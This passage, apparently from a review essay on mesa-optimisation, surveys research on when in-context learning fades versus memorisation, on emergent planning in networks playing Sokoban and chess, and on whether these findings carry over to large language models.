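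- A moderate penalty on large weights stopped the ability from fading for as long as the researchers trained, and it was memorising that declined instead.

Greater task diversity therefore helped in-context learning, as in the other studies. The effect of width differed from that in Wurgaft and colleagues' study, where wider networks memorised more, but the two teams widened different parts of the network. Singh and colleagues widened the channel that carries information from layer to layer, which memorising and in-context learning have to share. When they trained networks on data that only one of these methods could solve, extra width reliably improved memorising but not in-context learning. They infer that a wider channel preserved in-context learning by reducing competition between the two. Wurgaft and colleagues widened the layers between the attention layers, where earlier research suggests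 that transformers store much of what they memorise. A claim that larger networks do more or less in-context learning is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which part is larger.

A network that can solve its task by memorising does not obviously need to learn in context first. In a 2025 follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh and colleagues report that the network's final method combines memorising with using the examples. They propose that this mixed method and pure in-context learning help each other develop while also competing. In-context learning may then appear partly as a by-product of the mixed method, rather than because the task rewards it.

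In-context learning in these experiments mostly consists of finding a match and copying its label, so it is not a learned optimiser. But it fades, which matters for any comparison of networks of different sizes. If the networks reach the same stage at different times, a difference measured only at the end of training could be due to timing rather than size.

### Planning in a box-pushing game

Game-playing networks come closer to what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, because choosing a good move can require comparing possible futures. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) studied Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers trained networks by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for success, without building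 in a model of the game or a search procedure.

Their main network had three stacked memory modules and ran through the stack three times before each move. The smaller version had one module and ran through it once. They trained both on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 different puzzles, so the experiment tests network size and number of puzzles together.

The larger network did better on new puzzles in every case. With 10,000 training puzzles, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new puzzles than on those it had trained on, while the smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. With seven boxes instead of four, the larger network's performance fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for the smaller network. Greater capacity led to less dependence on the training puzzles, the reverse of what Raventós and colleagues found in regression.

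The difference may depend on the kind of capacity added. The larger Sokoban network had about 300,000 more parameters, but it also did about three times as much computation per move, which helps a search more than it helps memorising. Guez and colleagues partly separated the effects of parameters and computation. A single module that ran nine times, with no more parameters than the smallest network, did worse than three modules that each ran three times. Nine modules that each ran once learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good as the three. Running one module more times therefore did not make up for having fewer modules, though both designs with several modules also carried out many steps in sequence.

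Networks trained on only 1,000 puzzles did poorly even on those puzzles. Guez and colleagues suggest that a varied set contains easy puzzles from which a network can work up to harder ones. If so, the number of puzzles affects how easily training finds a good method, as well as how much a good method helps. When they trained the networks to imitate an expert player, which avoids that problem, the larger network still generalised better.

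The networks improved when they had more time. This is better evidence of planning than good results on new puzzles, which could come from well-tuned rules. Guez and colleagues made the networks wait for up to ten steps before their first move, with nothing changing on the board. This raised the success rate on a harder set of puzzles by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, which did much worse at the game, did not improve with the extra time.

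### Plans inside the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for evidence of plans inside a network of the same design. For each square of the board, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the network's internal activity whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Another classifier predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. Both did far better than similar classifiers given only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

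The routes changed as the network computed. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In some puzzles, the network began with an obvious route that would fail, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

To check that the network was using these routes, Bush and colleagues changed them. They designed puzzles with a short and a long solution, then altered the network's activity so that its plan followed the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the puzzle the long way. The random changes were similar in size but pointed in arbitrary directions.

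| Change to the plan | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Random change in the same puzzles | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Random change in the same puzzles | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The network also began to benefit from waiting at about the same point in training as the plans appeared. This is the best evidence here that a network can learn to search without being programmed to. How the network compares plans is less certain than the rest, because the evidence comes from examples of routes it abandoned. A learned optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense would need an objective for comparing plans, and nobody has located one in this network.

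The experiment shows that such planning can arise, but not why. Its main results come from a single network design and size, and Bush and colleagues leave the effects of architecture and environment to future work. However, they also report evidence of planning in a different type of network trained on Sokoban, and in a network of the same design trained on a simplified Pac-Man, so the planning does not depend on one combination of network and game.

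### Chess and the replacement of search by capacity

A large enough network might not need to search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) studies a transformer that plays strong chess without explicit search. Amortising planning means doing the planning computation during training, so that the network can choose a move quickly when it plays. In Hubinger and colleagues' model, this corresponds to devoting more of the training to tuning and less to building a search.

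Hubinger and colleagues thought that such a network would plausibly have to learn a search, but we can't tell from strong play alone whether this one did. It may have enough capacity to recognise good moves from patterns instead of searching, or it may look ahead internally. Bush and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Erik Jenner and colleagues that found evidence of look-ahead inside a chess-playing network, so a network without a programmed search may still have learned one. But a transformer that chooses a move in a single pass can carry out only as many steps in sequence as its layers allow, so any search inside it would have to be short.

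Guez and colleagues' larger, nine-module network solved 80% of the hardest Sokoban puzzles in less than 48 minutes. A powerful search program guided by their smallest network solved 94%, but took ten hours. The extra capacity replaced most of what the program's search achieved. However, the larger network may itself have been searching, so this does not show that capacity replaced search altogether.

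### From small networks to frontier models

Frontier language models are far larger than any of these networks. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, has 70 billion parameters, about 45,000 times the number of weights in the layers of Raventós and colleagues' base network. Thresholds such as 8,192 or 32,768 tasks are therefore not useful for estimating how much variety a frontier model needs. Even within a single experiment, the threshold changed with network size and problem difficulty. For example, raising the number of regression coefficients from 8 to 32 increased it about fourfold.

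It is also unclear how to count the tasks in ordinary text. A paragraph of a novel and a page of accounts clearly differ, but two arithmetic problems might count as one task or two. Without a measure of task diversity, researchers can't assign language models of different sizes to the four combinations in the design.

Some findings are more likely to carry over than the numbers. In all the in-context learning experiments, more varied training favoured methods that work on new tasks. Text is extremely varied, and a few words are very common while most are rare. When Singh and colleagues gave their data a moderate imbalance of this kind, in-context learning peaked much later and faded slowly. With a more extreme imbalance, it never appeared. They suggest that the variety and imbalance of language may explain why nobody had reported in-context learning fading in large language models. In-context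 learning also faded in networks they trained on items built from a language model's internal representations of words, but those networks learned to label items rather than to predict text.

The effect of capacity is harder to extrapolate. Extra parameters increased memorising in regression, a wider channel between layers helped preserve in-context learning, and more modules and steps improved generalisation in Sokoban. A larger language model usually has more of all three, and often a longer input, so we can't clearly predict from its size alone whether it will search more or less than a smaller one.

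*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) reports a more direct test of optimisation in language models. The researchers built small models with a special layer that solves an optimisation problem over the text it has read so far. These models predicted text better than models with a simpler attention layer. With two layers, they did about as well as ordinary transformers, and with four they came close. This suggests that some optimisation within the input helps with predicting text, which is evidence of task demand. But the researchers built the optimiser in, and they acknowledge that the results are not enough to show that ordinary transformers learn one.

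Reinforcement learning has made the Sokoban results more relevant to language models. Bush and colleagues compare their network's plan revisions with those of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning to reason in writing, which sometimes identifies a mistake and tries another approach. Such training increases task demand by rewarding solutions to difficult problems, and the written reasoning gives the model more working memory for a search. If a model begins to plan after this training, the cause could be either the greater demand or the added memory.
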